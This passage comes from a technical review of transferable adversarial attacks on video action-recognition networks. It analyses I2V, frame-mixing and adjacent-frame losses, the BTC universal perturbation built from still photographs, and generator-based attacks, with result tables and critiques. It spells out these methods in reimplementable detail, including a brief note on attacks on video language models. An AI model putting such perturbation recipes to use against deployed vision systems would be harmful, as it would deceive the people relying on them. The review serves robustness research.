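| AlexNet | 42.73% | 58.17% | 20.79% | 34.71% |
| ResNet-101 | 62.04% | 75.00% | 20.30% | 41.38% |
| SqueezeNet | 38.61% | 54.25% | 14.19% | 28.21% |
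| VGG-16 | 35.81% | 55.25% | 17.33% | 27.50% |
| All four together | 65.67% | 77.88% | not tested | not tested |

I2V beats dispersion reduction by 18 to 42 points with every surrogate on both datasets. The two-feature example suggests why. Dispersion reduction would turn (3, 4) into something like (3.5, 3.5). This fully achieves the attack's objective, since the standard deviation is now zero, but the cosine with the original is still 0.99, and the score of the correct class has only fallen from 5 to 4.9.

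Flattening turns the feature vector more when few features are active. If a tenth of them are active, all equally strongly, the flat vector has a cosine of √0.1, or about 0.32, with the original. So dispersion reduction can also turn the features, but only as a side effect and always towards the same flat pattern. Some of the gap may come from tuning, because Wei and colleagues ran dispersion reduction with the settings they had chosen for I2V.

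Both attacks use the same image networks and can change each pixel value by up to 16, so I2V's success must depend heavily on the direction of the change, not just its size.

ResNet-101 is the best single surrogate for I2V, by 19 points on UCF-101 and 17 on Kinetics-400. Wei and colleagues suggest this is because its features are closer to those of the targets, which are all built on 3D versions of ResNet. If so, the test favours ResNet surrogates, and ResNet-101's lead might shrink against targets of another design.

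Another possible explanation is that ResNets are good surrogates for any target, since the skip gradient method improves transfer between image networks by relying more on the shortcut connections that ResNets have. The ResNet advantage also does not hold for every objective. Under dispersion reduction, ResNet-101 was no better than AlexNet on UCF-101, though it was 7 points better on Kinetics-400. A surrogate's accuracy is also a poor guide to how well its perturbations transfer. VGG-16 classifies ImageNet photographs much better than AlexNet does, but its perturbations transferred less well on both datasets.

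### The ensemble and the journal extension

In the ensemble version, ENS-I2V, the attacker adds up the cosine similarities from all four image networks and minimises the sum:

minimise Σₙ cos(gₙ(x + δ), gₙ(x)), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where gₙ stands for the chosen layer of network n. There is still only one perturbation per frame, and it has to turn the features of all four networks at once. The reasoning is the same as for input diversity and momentum. A change that works on several networks is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one.

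The ensemble gained 3.6 points over ResNet-101 alone on UCF-101 and 2.9 on Kinetics-400, and ResNet-101 alone did better against some individual targets. These are small gains for running four networks. One possible reason is that the sum weights the three weaker surrogates as heavily as the strongest. But an attacker without access to the target doesn't know in advance which surrogate is strongest. The ensemble gained about 21 points on UCF-101 and 17 on Kinetics-400 over the average single surrogate (computed), so it is mainly useful for avoiding a poor choice of surrogate.

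The same four researchers later extended the work in an article for *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*. Wei's *Curriculum Vitae* gives the article's title as *Adaptive Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos*. *Temporal Consistency Constrained Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Background Mixup for Action Recognition* (2025) dates the article to 2024 and says the extended attack still works by making the intermediate features of the clean and the perturbed frame less similar.

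### Do image and video networks share features?

Wei and colleagues attribute I2V's success to similarities between the intermediate features of image and video networks. If both networks respond to the same patterns in a frame, a perturbation that disrupts one network's response should also disrupt the other's.

Wei and colleagues first compared the features of image and video networks directly, by averaging each network's features over 400 random Kinetics-400 videos and computing the cosine similarity between the two kinds of network. In the supplement, which covers the second, third and fourth blocks of three video networks, they report similarities from 0.07 to 0.38 for clean videos, which is low for networks that supposedly share a feature space.

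The reported cosines are also hard to interpret, because it isn't obvious what value unrelated features from two networks would give. Features that have passed through a ReLU are never negative, so even unrelated ones have a positive cosine. If two unrelated vectors have normally distributed entries and every negative entry is set to zero, their expected cosine is about 1/π, or 0.32 (computed). Most of the reported values are lower than that. Sparser features would have a lower chance level, so 0.32 is only a rough guide, but a cosine of 0.3 need not indicate any resemblance.

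A low cosine does not rule out a resemblance either. The cosine compares the two vectors entry by entry, but separately trained networks may store the same pattern in different positions. If two networks detect the same two patterns in opposite order, one may output (3, 0) where the other outputs (0, 3), and the cosine is 0.

The table lists each image network's average feature similarity, over the three blocks and three video networks, beside its success rates with I2V, to see whether networks with more similar features make better surrogates. All the averages are computed.

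| Surrogate | Mean feature similarity | Success on UCF-101 | Success on Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.26 | 62.04% | 75.00% |
| SqueezeNet | 0.19 | 38.61% | 54.25% |
| VGG-16 | 0.13 | 35.81% | 55.25% |
| AlexNet | 0.12 | 42.73% | 58.17% |

ResNet-101 ranks first on every measure, as the explanation predicts, but the other three networks do not follow the pattern. AlexNet has the least similar features but is the second-best surrogate on both datasets. With only four networks, this is weak evidence either way, but the results give no reason to choose a surrogate by this kind of similarity.

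Wei and colleagues also repeated the comparison on videos they had perturbed with FGSM and BIM, using the video networks as surrogates. The similarities changed by at most 0.07. They conclude that a perturbation leaves the relation between the two feature spaces largely intact. That may be true, but the similarities would also change little if the two sets of features were unrelated.

Wei and colleagues computed perturbations on NL-101, a non-local video network, and measured the activity of the 2,048 channels just before the classification layer. The perturbations changed the activity in NL-101 and also in ResNet-101, an image network that had played no part in computing them. A perturbation made for one kind of network can therefore affect the late layers of the other, although here the transfer runs from video to image, the reverse of I2V. The experiment does not show that the affected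 channels determine the label.

After each of I2V's 60 iterations, they measured how similar the perturbed frames' features were to those of the clean frames, both in the image network and in a video network that the attack did not use. The two similarities fell together. Their correlation was 0.98 or 0.99 for AlexNet, ResNet-101 and SqueezeNet, whether the video network was SlowFast or TPN. For VGG-16, it was 0.92 with SlowFast and 0.95 with TPN.

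This is the best direct evidence for the explanation, but a correlation measures only whether two curves have the same shape. If the similarity fell from 1 to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 in the image network, and from 1 to 0.97, 0.94 and 0.91 in the video network, the correlation would be exactly 1, although the video network's features had hardly changed. Any steadily growing perturbation, including random noise, will also tend to push both networks' features further from their clean values. Comparing I2V with noise that grows at the same rate would show how much of the fall is specific to the attack.

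The success rates support a more modest version of the explanation. Changing the direction of an image classifier's middle-layer features often disturbs something an action network depends on, far more often than flattening those features with changes of the same size. This doesn't require the two networks to represent a frame in the same way.

*Cross-Modal Transferable Image-to-Video Attack on Video Quality Metrics* (2025) builds on the same observation about low-level features to attack networks that rate the visual quality of a video. Rating quality is a very different task from recognising actions, so successful transfer to these networks would suggest that the shared weakness lies in how networks process frames in general.

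### Could the targets have inherited their features?

Many video networks, including I3D, start training with weights copied from an image classifier. If the targets had started this way, it would be unsurprising for them to resemble image networks, and I2V might fail against video networks that started from other weights.

Wei and colleagues state that they trained their targets from scratch, but this statement is not enough to rule out weights inherited from image networks. The same four researchers published the code for a companion attack that uses the same six network designs. In the code's description, *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022) say that their Kinetics-400 networks are ready-trained ones from GluonCV, a public software library. GluonCV's *Getting Started with Pre-trained I3D Models on Kinetcis400*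 explains that 3D networks of the I3D type can take their starting weights from image networks. This does not establish that the I2V experiments used the GluonCV networks, or that those networks started from ImageNet weights.

A weakness can pass from one network to another through inherited weights. *From Pretrain to Pain* describes an attack that computes perturbations on an openly available video model and uses them against models fine-tuned from it. The attacker doesn't need to know the new model's task or training data. In this attack, though, the surrogate is the same network that the target was fine-tuned from.

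I2V's results provide a check that does not depend on how the targets were trained. A 3D ResNet cannot have started from the weights of AlexNet, SqueezeNet or VGG-16, because their layers have different shapes from a ResNet's. Attacks made on these three networks still succeeded 36% to 43% of the time on UCF-101 and 54% to 58% on Kinetics-400. Direct copying of weights cannot explain those rates, and could at most explain the extra success of attacks made on ResNet-101.

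Shared weights seem to explain little of even the ResNet-101 surrogate's lead over the other surrogates. Three of the six targets have 101 layers and three have 50, and only the deeper ones could have started from the weights of an image ResNet-101. Yet the ResNet-101 surrogate did slightly worse against the deeper targets, averaging 61.1% against 63.0% on UCF-101 and 72.8% against 77.3% on Kinetics-400 (computed). The other surrogates also did worse against the deeper targets, by about 8.6 points on UCF-101 and 5.8 on Kinetics-400. After adjusting for this difference, matching the target's depth perhaps added 7 points for ResNet-101 on UCF-101 and 1 on Kinetics-400. Both gains are much smaller than its lead over the other surrogates, and similar design could explain them as easily as shared weights.

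If the targets started from any network trained on ImageNet, they might still have kept features that all such networks tend to learn. Testing this would require training the same target twice, once from ImageNet weights and once from random ones, and attacking both.

### How far action networks rely on static appearance

A video network trained from scratch could also come to resemble an image classifier because of the datasets it is trained on. If a swimming pool is enough to identify a clip as swimming, the network is likely to learn features for swimming pools, and an image classifier learns similar ones.

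Published accuracies suggest that a network can do well on Kinetics-400 without filtering over time. The *Model Zoo Summary* of MMAction2, a public library of video networks, lists several C2D networks, whose convolutions span height and width but not time. Starting from ImageNet weights, they reach between 73.44% and 74.97% accuracy. The I2V targets, which do filter over time, reach between 75.17% and 79.70%. The two sets of networks come from different software and training runs, so the gap is only approximate, but omitting temporal filters seems to lower accuracy by no more than about six points. The small gap for TimeSformer on the same dataset also suggests that Kinetics-400 depends little on temporal information.

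*Boosting Adversarial Transferability using Dynamic Cues* (2023) freezes the weights of image transformers and adds a small trainable part that handles time. The frozen networks keep their accuracy on ImageNet and also do reasonably well on video datasets, so features learned from photographs already contain much of the information needed to recognize actions.

These results show that static appearance is often enough to recognize an action, but not that a network with temporal filters relies on it, since such a network could reach the same label through motion. The still-clip experiment of Hwang, Zhang and colleagues gives more direct evidence. With one clean frame repeated throughout each clip, I3D and X3D still gave the right label about two thirds of the time. They may rely on appearance more than this result suggests, because repeating one frame also removes objects visible only in other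 frames.

I2V can fool a network on such clips by disturbing the appearance on which the label depends. It may also work on some of the remaining clips, because a network detects motion by comparing features such as edges between frames, and a perturbation that disturbs the edges can disrupt the comparison.

With every surrogate, both I2V and dispersion reduction succeed more often on Kinetics-400 than on UCF-101. If reliance on appearance were the only factor, I2V should do better on UCF-101, where combining frames adds almost nothing to accuracy. A likely reason for the difference is that Kinetics-400 has about four times as many classes, many of them similar, and its networks are less accurate on clean clips, at 75% to 80% compared with 81% to 90% on UCF-101. When the target only just classifies a clip correctly, a smaller change is enough to make it misclassify the clip. Because the datasets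 differ in these ways, we can't determine how much the attack depends on static appearance by comparing them.

Wei and colleagues tested I2V only on UCF-101 and Kinetics-400. Something-Something v2 would better test whether I2V works mainly by disturbing static appearance, because that dataset's labels are hard to predict from single frames. If it does, its success rate should be lower there, at least against target models whose clean predictions are equally confident.

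Wei and colleagues regard the lack of temporal information as a weakness of I2V. On Kinetics-400, attacks computed on the video network TPN-101 transferred better than those computed on the image ensemble. In the supplement, they attribute this to the richer motion in that dataset, which TPN-101 captures and an image network cannot, and they name adding temporal information to the image networks as the next step.

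## Optimising the frames of a clip together

I2V computes each frame's perturbation independently of the other frames. An attacker can instead use an objective that involves several frames at once, while still needing only an image network. Two attacks from 2023 do this. Wang and colleagues optimise the frames of one particular clip together, while Kim, Son and colleagues, in *Breaking Temporal Consistency*, use still photographs to make a universal perturbation that can be applied to any video.

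In both attacks, the surrogate still processes one image at a time. Only the objective takes time into account, by comparing the features of images that I2V would not compare with each other.

### Mixing frames

Wang and colleagues keep I2V's cosine similarity but apply it to blends of frames. Take two frames x₁ and x₂ with perturbations δ₁ and δ₂. The clean blend is u = (x₁ + x₂)/2, which looks like a double exposure, and the perturbed blend is

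v = u + (δ₁ + δ₂)/2

The frame-mixing loss is cos(g(v), g(u)), averaged over several blends, where g is again the features at the chosen layer. The attacker minimises this loss, so the two perturbations must together change the direction of the blend's features.

In its general form, the loss covers every weighted average of the clip's frames, and I2V is the special case in which one frame has all the weight. There are infinitely many such averages, so Wang and colleagues sample three random mixtures, each an equal average of two frames. A 32-frame clip has 496 possible pairs, and three pairs include at most six frames. To cover the whole clip, the attack must therefore either draw three mixtures for each frame or draw new ones as it goes, but Wang and colleagues do not specify which. They compute the features of the clean mixtures in advance and store them, which saves much of the extra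 computation.

They expected mixing to give more varied and stronger gradients. To check, they attacked 400 random Kinetics-400 videos with VGG-16 as the surrogate. Mixing produced larger gradients than I2V and a higher loss on the target network NL-101. The larger gradients explain little, because Adam's steps are about the same length either way, and the higher loss is mostly another sign that the attack works better.

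Another explanation, suggested by the formula, is that frame mixing pushes perturbations towards agreement. The perturbed blend depends only on the average of the two perturbations. If both raise a pixel value by 16, the blend rises by 16, but if one raises it by 16 and the other lowers it by 16, the blend does not change. Each mixture also sends the same gradient to both of its frames, although a frame that appears in several mixtures receives a different combination of gradients than its partners do.

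An averaging filter in a video network blends frames in a very similar way. If an inflated filter spans two frames, its response equals the original image filter's response to the average of those frames. A perturbation trained on blends may transfer better because it still works after this averaging. This is only a hypothesis, and the similarity is imperfect because mixing combines random frames that may be far apart, while an early temporal filter combines neighbouring frames.

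The number of frames and mixtures made little difference. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, I2V succeeded 36.63% of the time on UCF-101 and 56.42% on Kinetics-400, averaged over the six target networks. All four mixing settings that Wang and colleagues tried did better, with success rates of 42.90% to 45.05% on UCF-101 and 64.46% to 66.04% on Kinetics-400. Blending three frames had the lowest success rate of the four on both datasets.

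### Making neighbouring frames less alike

The second part of the attack is an adjacent-frame loss. For a clip of T frames, it is the average cosine similarity between the features of each perturbed frame and the next:

L_adj = (1/(T − 1)) Σᵢ cos(g(xᵢ + δᵢ), g(xᵢ₊₁ + δᵢ₊₁))

The attacker minimises L_mix + λL_adj, where L_mix is the frame-mixing loss and λ is a weight set to 0.01. The other settings are the same as in I2V.

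Neighbouring frames of a real video usually have very similar features. Wang and colleagues argue that action networks rely on this similarity to follow movement, so destroying it should remove temporal cues. Whether this helps the attack depends on how the target network combines frames, as in the earlier filter example.

*Toy example 5: two neighbouring frames.* Two neighbouring frames have the same clean features, (3, 4). As in toy example 4, the correct class has weights (0.6, 0.8) and a rival class has weights (0.8, −0.6). The attack rotates each frame's features by 60 degrees, which lowers their cosine similarity with the clean features to 0.5.

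If the attack turns both frames towards a rival class, each frame gives the correct class a score of 2.5 and the rival a score of 4.33. The average of the two frames gives the same scores, so the rival wins. If the attack instead turns the second frame the opposite way, the cosine between the frames drops from 1 to −0.5, which the adjacent-frame loss favours. But the sideways parts then cancel in the average, so the rival scores 0 while the correct class still scores 2.5, and the attack fails.

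A target that subtracts one frame's features from the other's gives the reverse result. The first attack leaves the difference at zero, as in the clean clip, while the second creates a difference of length 8.66, which the target could wrongly detect as movement.

A large weight on the adjacent-frame loss is therefore risky when the target is unknown. Wang and colleagues tested three weights by adding the loss to I2V, without mixing, on VGG-16.

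| Weight λ | UCF-101 | Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (I2V) | 36.63% | 56.42% |
| 0.001 | 37.29% | 56.33% |
| 0.01 | 38.61% | 58.75% |
| 0.1 | 35.14% | 56.33% |

With a weight of 0.1, the attack does slightly worse than I2V on both datasets. Wang and colleagues suggest that too large a weight interferes with the main objective. Both objectives share each frame's perturbation budget of 16, and a change that separates a frame from its neighbour may not be the one that best hides its content.

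Adding the adjacent-frame loss to I2V also changes nothing if the clip is completely still, because I2V's perturbations are then identical in every frame and the loss has no gradient.

Before relying on this loss, Wang and colleagues checked whether the similarity of neighbouring frames measured with an image network correlates with the similarity measured with a video network. They compared four image networks with the video network TPN-101 on 400 clean Kinetics-400 videos. The correlations were 0.91 for AlexNet, 0.93 for SqueezeNet, 0.94 for VGG-16 and 0.997 for ResNet-101.

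High correlations are unsurprising, because almost any network will produce similar features for frames that hardly differ and less similar ones for frames with a lot of movement between them. A stricter test would be to use a perturbation to lower the similarity between the frames' features in the image network, then measure whether it also falls in the video network.

### What each loss contributes

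Wang and colleagues ran each loss separately on all four surrogates. The table gives success rates averaged over the six targets. The baseline is their own run of I2V with its published code, so its rates differ slightly from those Wei and colleagues reported.

| Dataset and surrogate | I2V | Mixing only | Adjacent-frame loss only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101, AlexNet | 39.4% | 41.6% | 43.1% | 45.9% |
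| UCF-101, ResNet-101 | 61.2% | 63.5% | 67.3% | 68.8% |
| UCF-101, SqueezeNet | 36.3% | 41.9% | 36.8% | 44.6% |
| UCF-101, VGG-16 | 36.6% | 44.1% | 38.6% | 46.7% |
| Kinetics-400, AlexNet | 57.8% | 59.3% | 58.8% | 62.3% |
| Kinetics-400, ResNet-101 | 75.8% | 78.6% | 77.6% | 79.6% |
| Kinetics-400, SqueezeNet | 55.4% | 61.0% | 54.8% | 62.3% |
| Kinetics-400, VGG-16 | 56.4% | 66.0% | 58.8% | 69.5% |

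(For the last entry, their chart shows 70.0%, but the rates for the six targets average 69.5%.)

Mixing is more dependable than the adjacent-frame loss. It helps with every surrogate on both datasets, by an average of 4.4 points on UCF-101 and 4.9 on Kinetics-400 (computed). The adjacent-frame loss adds an average of 3.1 and 1.2 points, and slightly hurts with SqueezeNet on Kinetics-400. Using both gives, on average, a slightly larger gain than the sum of the separate gains. This is odd if mixing pushes perturbations towards agreement and the adjacent-frame loss pushes them apart. One possible reason is that the adjacent-frame loss has a small weight, so it can separate neighbouring frames' perturbations without undoing the agreement across the clip.

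Some of these differences are small in absolute terms. On UCF-101, 101 test videos and six targets give 606 attempts. With VGG-16, I2V succeeded in 222 of them, I2V with the adjacent-frame loss in 234, I2V with mixing in 267, and I2V with both in 283 (computed). The twelve extra successes from the adjacent-frame loss are weak evidence, especially as λ = 0.01 was the best of three values tried on the same targets. Wang and colleagues' success rate for I2V with AlexNet was also 3.3 points below the rate in the original paper, though the two runs may have used different videos.

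The result with ResNet-101 on UCF-101 is better evidence for the adjacent-frame loss, which added 6.1 points there with a weight chosen on another surrogate. Wang and colleagues attribute this gain to ResNet-101's near-perfect correlation with the video network, and SqueezeNet's poor result to its weaker correlation. AlexNet does not fit this explanation, because it has the lowest correlation of the four surrogates but the second-largest gain on UCF-101.

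The results on UCF-101 and Kinetics-400 also give little support to the idea that the loss works by hiding movement. If it did, it should help more where temporal cues matter more. But combining frames adds almost nothing to accuracy on UCF-101, and the average gain from the loss is larger there than on Kinetics-400. The comparison is not decisive, because neither dataset depends much on frame order.

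With both losses, success rose in 58 of the 60 combinations of surrogate, target and dataset, counting the four-network ensemble as a fifth surrogate (computed). TPN-101 was the target in both exceptions. Averaged over the four single surrogates, the gains were about 10 points against non-local networks on both datasets and 5 to 8 points against SlowFast and TPN. Non-local networks relate features from distant frames, which may be why mixing distant frames helps most against them.

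Coupling the frames adds less when the surrogate is good. For the ensemble, it raised the average from 68.16% to 72.61% on UCF-101 and from 78.83% to 82.29% on Kinetics-400. Wang and colleagues also tried DenseNet-121, a newer image network than the other four, on Kinetics-400. With it, I2V reached 81.69% alone, 82.00% with the adjacent-frame loss, 82.63% with mixing and 84.00% with both. Replacing VGG-16 with DenseNet-121 helped I2V far more than coupling the frames did.

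### A universal perturbation from photographs

Wang and colleagues' attack, like I2V, has to run again for every new clip. But Kim and colleagues' method, BTC (breaking temporal consistency), computes 32 frames of perturbation just once, and the attacker can then add them to any video without knowing what it shows.

The only data required are still images. Kim and colleagues took ten photographs from each of ImageNet's thousand classes and went through them one at a time, improving one frame of the perturbation with each photograph. For a photograph x and perturbation frame δₙ, the steps are:

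1. Make four noisy copies of x by adding random noise within the budget of 16, and compute their features.
2. Compute the features of x + δₙ and their cosine similarity to each of the four noisy copies. The sum is the adversarial loss.
3. Add the four nearest perturbation frames, δₙ₋₂, δₙ₋₁, δₙ₊₁ and δₙ₊₂, to the same photograph, and compute the similarity of each result to x + δₙ. The sum is the temporal similarity loss, BTC's version of an adjacent-frame loss.
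4. Add the two losses, take one Adam step of size 0.004 on δₙ, and clip it to the budget.
5. Move on to the next photograph and the next frame, returning to the first frame after the thirty-second.

With 10,000 photographs, each frame receives about 312 updates. For every five or so 32-frame clips, I2V performs as many updates as this whole procedure, although each BTC update also requires the features of eight more images (all figures computed).

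The noise is meant to keep the perturbation from overfitting to the photographs. I2V compares a perturbed image with one clean image, so a few features that are fragile in that image can lower the cosine. In BTC the perturbed image has to differ from several noisy versions at once, so an effect that random noise would also produce counts for less.

The temporal similarity loss is computed on a short imitation video, made by adding each frame of the perturbation to the same photograph. The video's frames therefore differ only in the perturbation. The perturbation frames all start at the same tiny value that I2V uses, where the temporal loss has no gradient. But each frame's first update comes from a different photograph, which separates the frames and lets the loss take effect.

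Kim and colleagues illustrate the result by measuring how similar the frames of UCF-101 videos are in an image network's features. In clean videos, the frames closest in time are the most similar. A universal version of I2V lowers the similarity between all frames, while BTC makes the closest frames the least similar.

If a video is longer than 32 frames, the attacker repeats the perturbation. Kim and colleagues played it twice in all their Kinetics-400 tests, which used 64 frames. On UCF-101, they also shifted it by one to eight frames, and the success rate stayed about the same. A shift was unlikely to matter because BTC's optimisation treats all positions alike. This is a practical advantage over perturbations tied to a particular starting frame, like those on C3D, which weakened when the target's clip began at a different frame.

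### How much BTC gains

Kim and colleagues tested BTC on the same six network designs. They used Wei and colleagues' trained models for UCF-101 and pretrained models from Gluon for Kinetics-400. For comparison, they adapted I2V to compute a universal perturbation from the same photographs. The average success rates over the six targets were as follows.

| Surrogate | Universal I2V, Kinetics-400 | BTC, Kinetics-400 | Universal I2V, UCF-101 | BTC, UCF-101 |
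|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 65.90% | 79.31% | 30.48% | 51.96% |
| VGG-16 | 52.06% | 73.41% | 15.46% | 42.85% |
| SqueezeNet | 59.99% | 64.83% | 20.88% | 27.64% |

BTC beat universal I2V against every target with every surrogate. The average gain over the three surrogates is 13.2 points on Kinetics-400 and 18.5 on UCF-101 (computed). The gain is again smallest with SqueezeNet. With that surrogate, BTC reaches 27.64% on UCF-101, almost the same as the 27.49% of a universal perturbation made with the translation-invariant attack. That attack smooths the gradient so that the perturbation depends less on exact position in the image, and it uses no temporal loss.

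These rates are not comparable with those of Wei or Wang and colleagues, who tested only videos that every target had classified correctly. Kim and colleagues took five random videos per class from Kinetics-400 and defined the success rate as the share of attacked videos that the target misclassifies. They do not mention excluding videos that the target already misclassified. The targets' average accuracy on clean videos was 71.4% for Kinetics-400 and 90.4% for UCF-101, so if nothing was excluded, the success rate would be about 29% on Kinetics-400 and 10% on UCF-101 even without any perturbation.

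A rough correction for this is to assume that the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one. With ResNet-101, BTC's success rate on the videos that the target had classified correctly would then be about 71% on Kinetics-400 and 47% on UCF-101, compared with 52% and 23% for universal I2V (computed). Both methods' rates fall, but BTC's lead grows from 13 to 19 points on Kinetics-400 and from 21 to 24 on UCF-101.

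The content of the training images mattered surprisingly little. When Kim and colleagues replaced the ImageNet photographs with frames from UCF-101 videos, BTC with ResNet-101 scored 79.16% on Kinetics-400 and 51.12% on UCF-101, slightly less than with the photographs. Since the perturbation has to work on any video, varied images may be more useful than images that resemble the target's data.

BTC differs from universal I2V in two ways, the added noise and the temporal loss, so the table does not show how much each contributes. In a separate test on UCF-101, Kim and colleagues first varied the number of noisy copies without the temporal loss and found that four worked best. Keeping four copies and adding the loss on the two nearest frames gave a much higher success rate than using six copies without the loss, which takes the same amount of computation. Extending the loss to frames two steps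 away gave the best result.

The temporal loss therefore contributes something beyond noise and extra computation. Kim and colleagues chose these settings by their success against the same six UCF-101 targets, as Wei and colleagues did on Kinetics-400, so the UCF-101 rates are probably a little too high. The gains on Kinetics-400, with the same settings, are less subject to this bias.

### Would one repeated frame do as well?

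BTC's perturbation varies from frame to frame, but the temporal loss may also change how strong each individual frame is, so either effect, or both, could explain why BTC succeeds.

Two perturbed copies of a photograph start with the same features. To make their features orthogonal, the attack must turn the features of at least one copy 45 degrees or more away from those of the clean photograph. Minimising the similarity between the copies therefore tends to move them further from the original, which is also the aim of the adversarial loss. The extra success could come from this added distance, even if the variation between the copies had no effect.

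To separate the two explanations, one could repeat a single frame of the finished BTC perturbation through the whole clip and measure the success rate. With ResNet-101 on UCF-101, a rate near BTC's 52% would mean that the individual frames had become stronger and that variation between frames was unnecessary, while a rate near universal I2V's 30% would mean that the variation matters.

Kim and colleagues do not report this control in the main paper or its supplement. Their closest test repeated 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 of the perturbation frames to fill a 32-frame clip, and even two frames performed about as well as the full 32.

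This result shows that the attacker does not need a long sequence of different perturbations. It also casts some doubt on whether the perturbations need to vary, at least against SlowFast. Two perturbations repeated in turn alternate A B A B, so if SlowFast's slow pathway samples every fourth frame, as in the version that Hwang, Kim and colleagues attacked, it receives only one of them. The fast pathway may still receive both, and an average over six targets could hide a drop for SlowFast, so separate rates for each target would be more informative.

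Kim and colleagues also compared the video networks' features for clean and attacked videos. BTC made these features less similar than any other transferred perturbation they tested. This result would be expected under either explanation, because stronger frames and more variation would each disturb a video network's features.

In white-box attacks, Hwang, Zhang and colleagues found that a perturbation was less effective when it had to be the same in every frame than when it could vary. They also found that single frames taken from an attacked clip lost most of their effect on I3D when repeated. But those perturbations were computed using the target's own gradients. BTC's frames differ from their neighbours without being fitted to any filter, so they might lose much less of their effect when repeated.

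### Why a universal perturbation might gain more

The adjacent-frame loss added an average of 1 to 3 points to Wang and colleagues' per-video attack, while BTC gained 13 to 19 points over universal I2V. Part of the difference comes from BTC's noise and from how each team counted successes. The rest may have several causes, but no experiment has tested them against each other, so the explanations below are hypotheses.

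The simplest explanation, though it cannot be the whole one, is that a universal perturbation has more room to improve. With ResNet-101, I2V succeeded about 61% of the time on UCF-101 when it could fit the perturbation to each frame, but only 30% of the time when it had to use one perturbation for all videos. Almost any useful addition might raise the lower rate more. But per-video I2V with SqueezeNet or VGG-16 also failed in more than 60% of attempts on UCF-101, and the adjacent-frame loss raised their success rates by only 0.5 and 2.0 points.

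Alternatively, per-video perturbations may already vary enough between frames. I2V fits each perturbation to its own frame, so the perturbations change as the scene moves. A universal perturbation does not depend on the scene. If its frames are all optimised for the same objective on the same kind of images, they may end up nearly the same, and filters that respond to change would then largely cancel them. The temporal loss would prevent this. However, universal I2V lowered the similarity between video frames in the UCF-101 test, whereas near-identical perturbations would be expected to raise it, so the frames of its perturbation were probably not close copies.

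Varying the perturbation across frames could also help when a pattern doesn't suit a video. A universal pattern that disrupts features of grass and sky, for example, may do little in a kitchen. If a clip contains 32 different patterns, some are likely to suit it, and video networks can be very sensitive to a few frames. A per-video attack needs this variation less because it fits the perturbation to every frame. But if a few unusually effective patterns were essential, using only two of the 32 should have weakened BTC more than it did.

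The two adjacent-frame losses also differ. Wang and colleagues give theirs a weight of 0.01 and found that 0.1 was too high, while BTC uses a weight of 1 and covers four neighbours instead of two. BTC compares copies of one photograph, so its loss can succeed only by changing features through the perturbation, whereas Wang and colleagues compare real frames, which already differ. BTC's loss may therefore act mainly as a second adversarial loss, as the geometric argument suggests. A universal perturbation can also be trained with a larger weight on this loss because it has no closely fitted solution to disrupt.

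This last explanation seems the most likely, because it accounts for both the larger gain and the larger weight that BTC can use. The repeated-frame control would test it, as would applying BTC's loss, at its full weight, to perturbations made for individual videos. Kim and colleagues did not compare their method with Wang and colleagues' attack, so a comparison of the two under equal conditions is also missing.

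### Generators trained on still images

In *GCMA* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2023), Kai Chen and the four researchers behind I2V train a generator, a network that takes an image and outputs a perturbation for it, instead of optimising each perturbation directly. Training takes a lot of computation, but afterwards each frame needs only one pass through the generator, whereas I2V needs 60 rounds of gradient computation. The perturbation can also depend on the frame, unlike BTC's fixed pattern.

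*ReToMe-VA* (2024), which presents a different, diffusion-based video attack, describes how GCMA handles the difference between photographs and video. GCMA trains its generator on ImageNet, whose images contain no movement, so it adds a random motion module and a temporal consistency loss on intermediate features.

A generator trained on photographs might need artificial motion. If an attacker makes a training clip by repeating one photograph, the generator receives the same input each time and returns the same perturbation, so it learns nothing about how its output should change when the scene moves. If the attacker instead shifts the photograph slightly from one frame to the next, as a panning camera would, a loss can compare the features of successive frames as the picture moves. This movement is still much simpler than a person throwing a ball, where one part of the picture moves and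 the rest stays in place.

GCMA's consistency loss, judging by its name, encourages agreement over time, whereas BTC penalises it. The two aims need not conflict. A generator that is sensitive to every small change in its input could produce random fluctuations in the perturbation, which would partly cancel in an averaging filter. BTC avoids this instability by starting from a fixed pattern, then adds differences by design. Which approach transfers better would depend on the target's filters, and a perturbation that changes sharply between frames also gives a defender more to detect.

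Recent attacks have moved from action classifiers to video language models, which answer questions about a video in text. *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs* (2025) cites attacks by Wei, Wang, Kim and their colleagues as evidence that image surrogates can work against video networks, but notes that these attacks were built for classifiers without a language component. An earlier attack perturbed only the key frames, so a target that sampled other frames could miss the perturbation entirely. The 2025 paper's method solves this by computing perturbations for selected key frames and copying each one to the rest of its segment of the video. This makes the perturbation constant within each segment, the opposite of what BTC does.

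Some recent attacks still use generators. *CAVALRY-V* (2025) trains one on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, before using it against video language models. The training objective targets both the model's text output and its visual features, so it uses much more than an image classifier. Zhang, Sun and Fang (2026), in *A temporal-aware generative network for cross-modal video universal adversarial perturbation generation*, combine the two lines of work from 2023 in a generator that takes time into account and produces universal perturbations.

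## Teaching an image transformer about time before the attack

Wang and Kim and their colleagues changed the attacker's objective but not the image network. An attacker can also modify the surrogate image network so that it takes a whole clip as input. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability using Dynamic Cues*, Naseer, Mahmood and colleagues do this with three image transformers: DeiT, trained on labelled ImageNet photographs; DINO, trained on ImageNet photographs without labels; and CLIP's image encoder, trained on captioned pictures. They freeze each network's weights and train a small addition on labelled videos.

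### From eight frames to one sequence

Like TimeSformer, an image transformer works on patch vectors, called tokens, and uses 196 for each frame. It adds one more vector, the class token, whose final value summarises the image and goes to the classifier. Processing the patches of eight frames together would take 64 times as many comparisons as processing a single frame (computed). Naseer and colleagues avoid this by compressing each frame into a single extra token, called a temporal prompt.

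1. A new attention block takes the patch tokens of all eight frames and lets them exchange information.
2. The block's outputs are averaged over the 196 positions in each frame, which gives eight temporal prompts.
3. One frame, chosen at random, also supplies its 196 ordinary patch tokens.
4. The frozen transformer processes the temporal prompts and these patch tokens together with two class tokens, the original one for images and a new one for time. That makes 206 tokens (computed).
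5. A new classifier takes the average of the nine temporal outputs and predicts the action.

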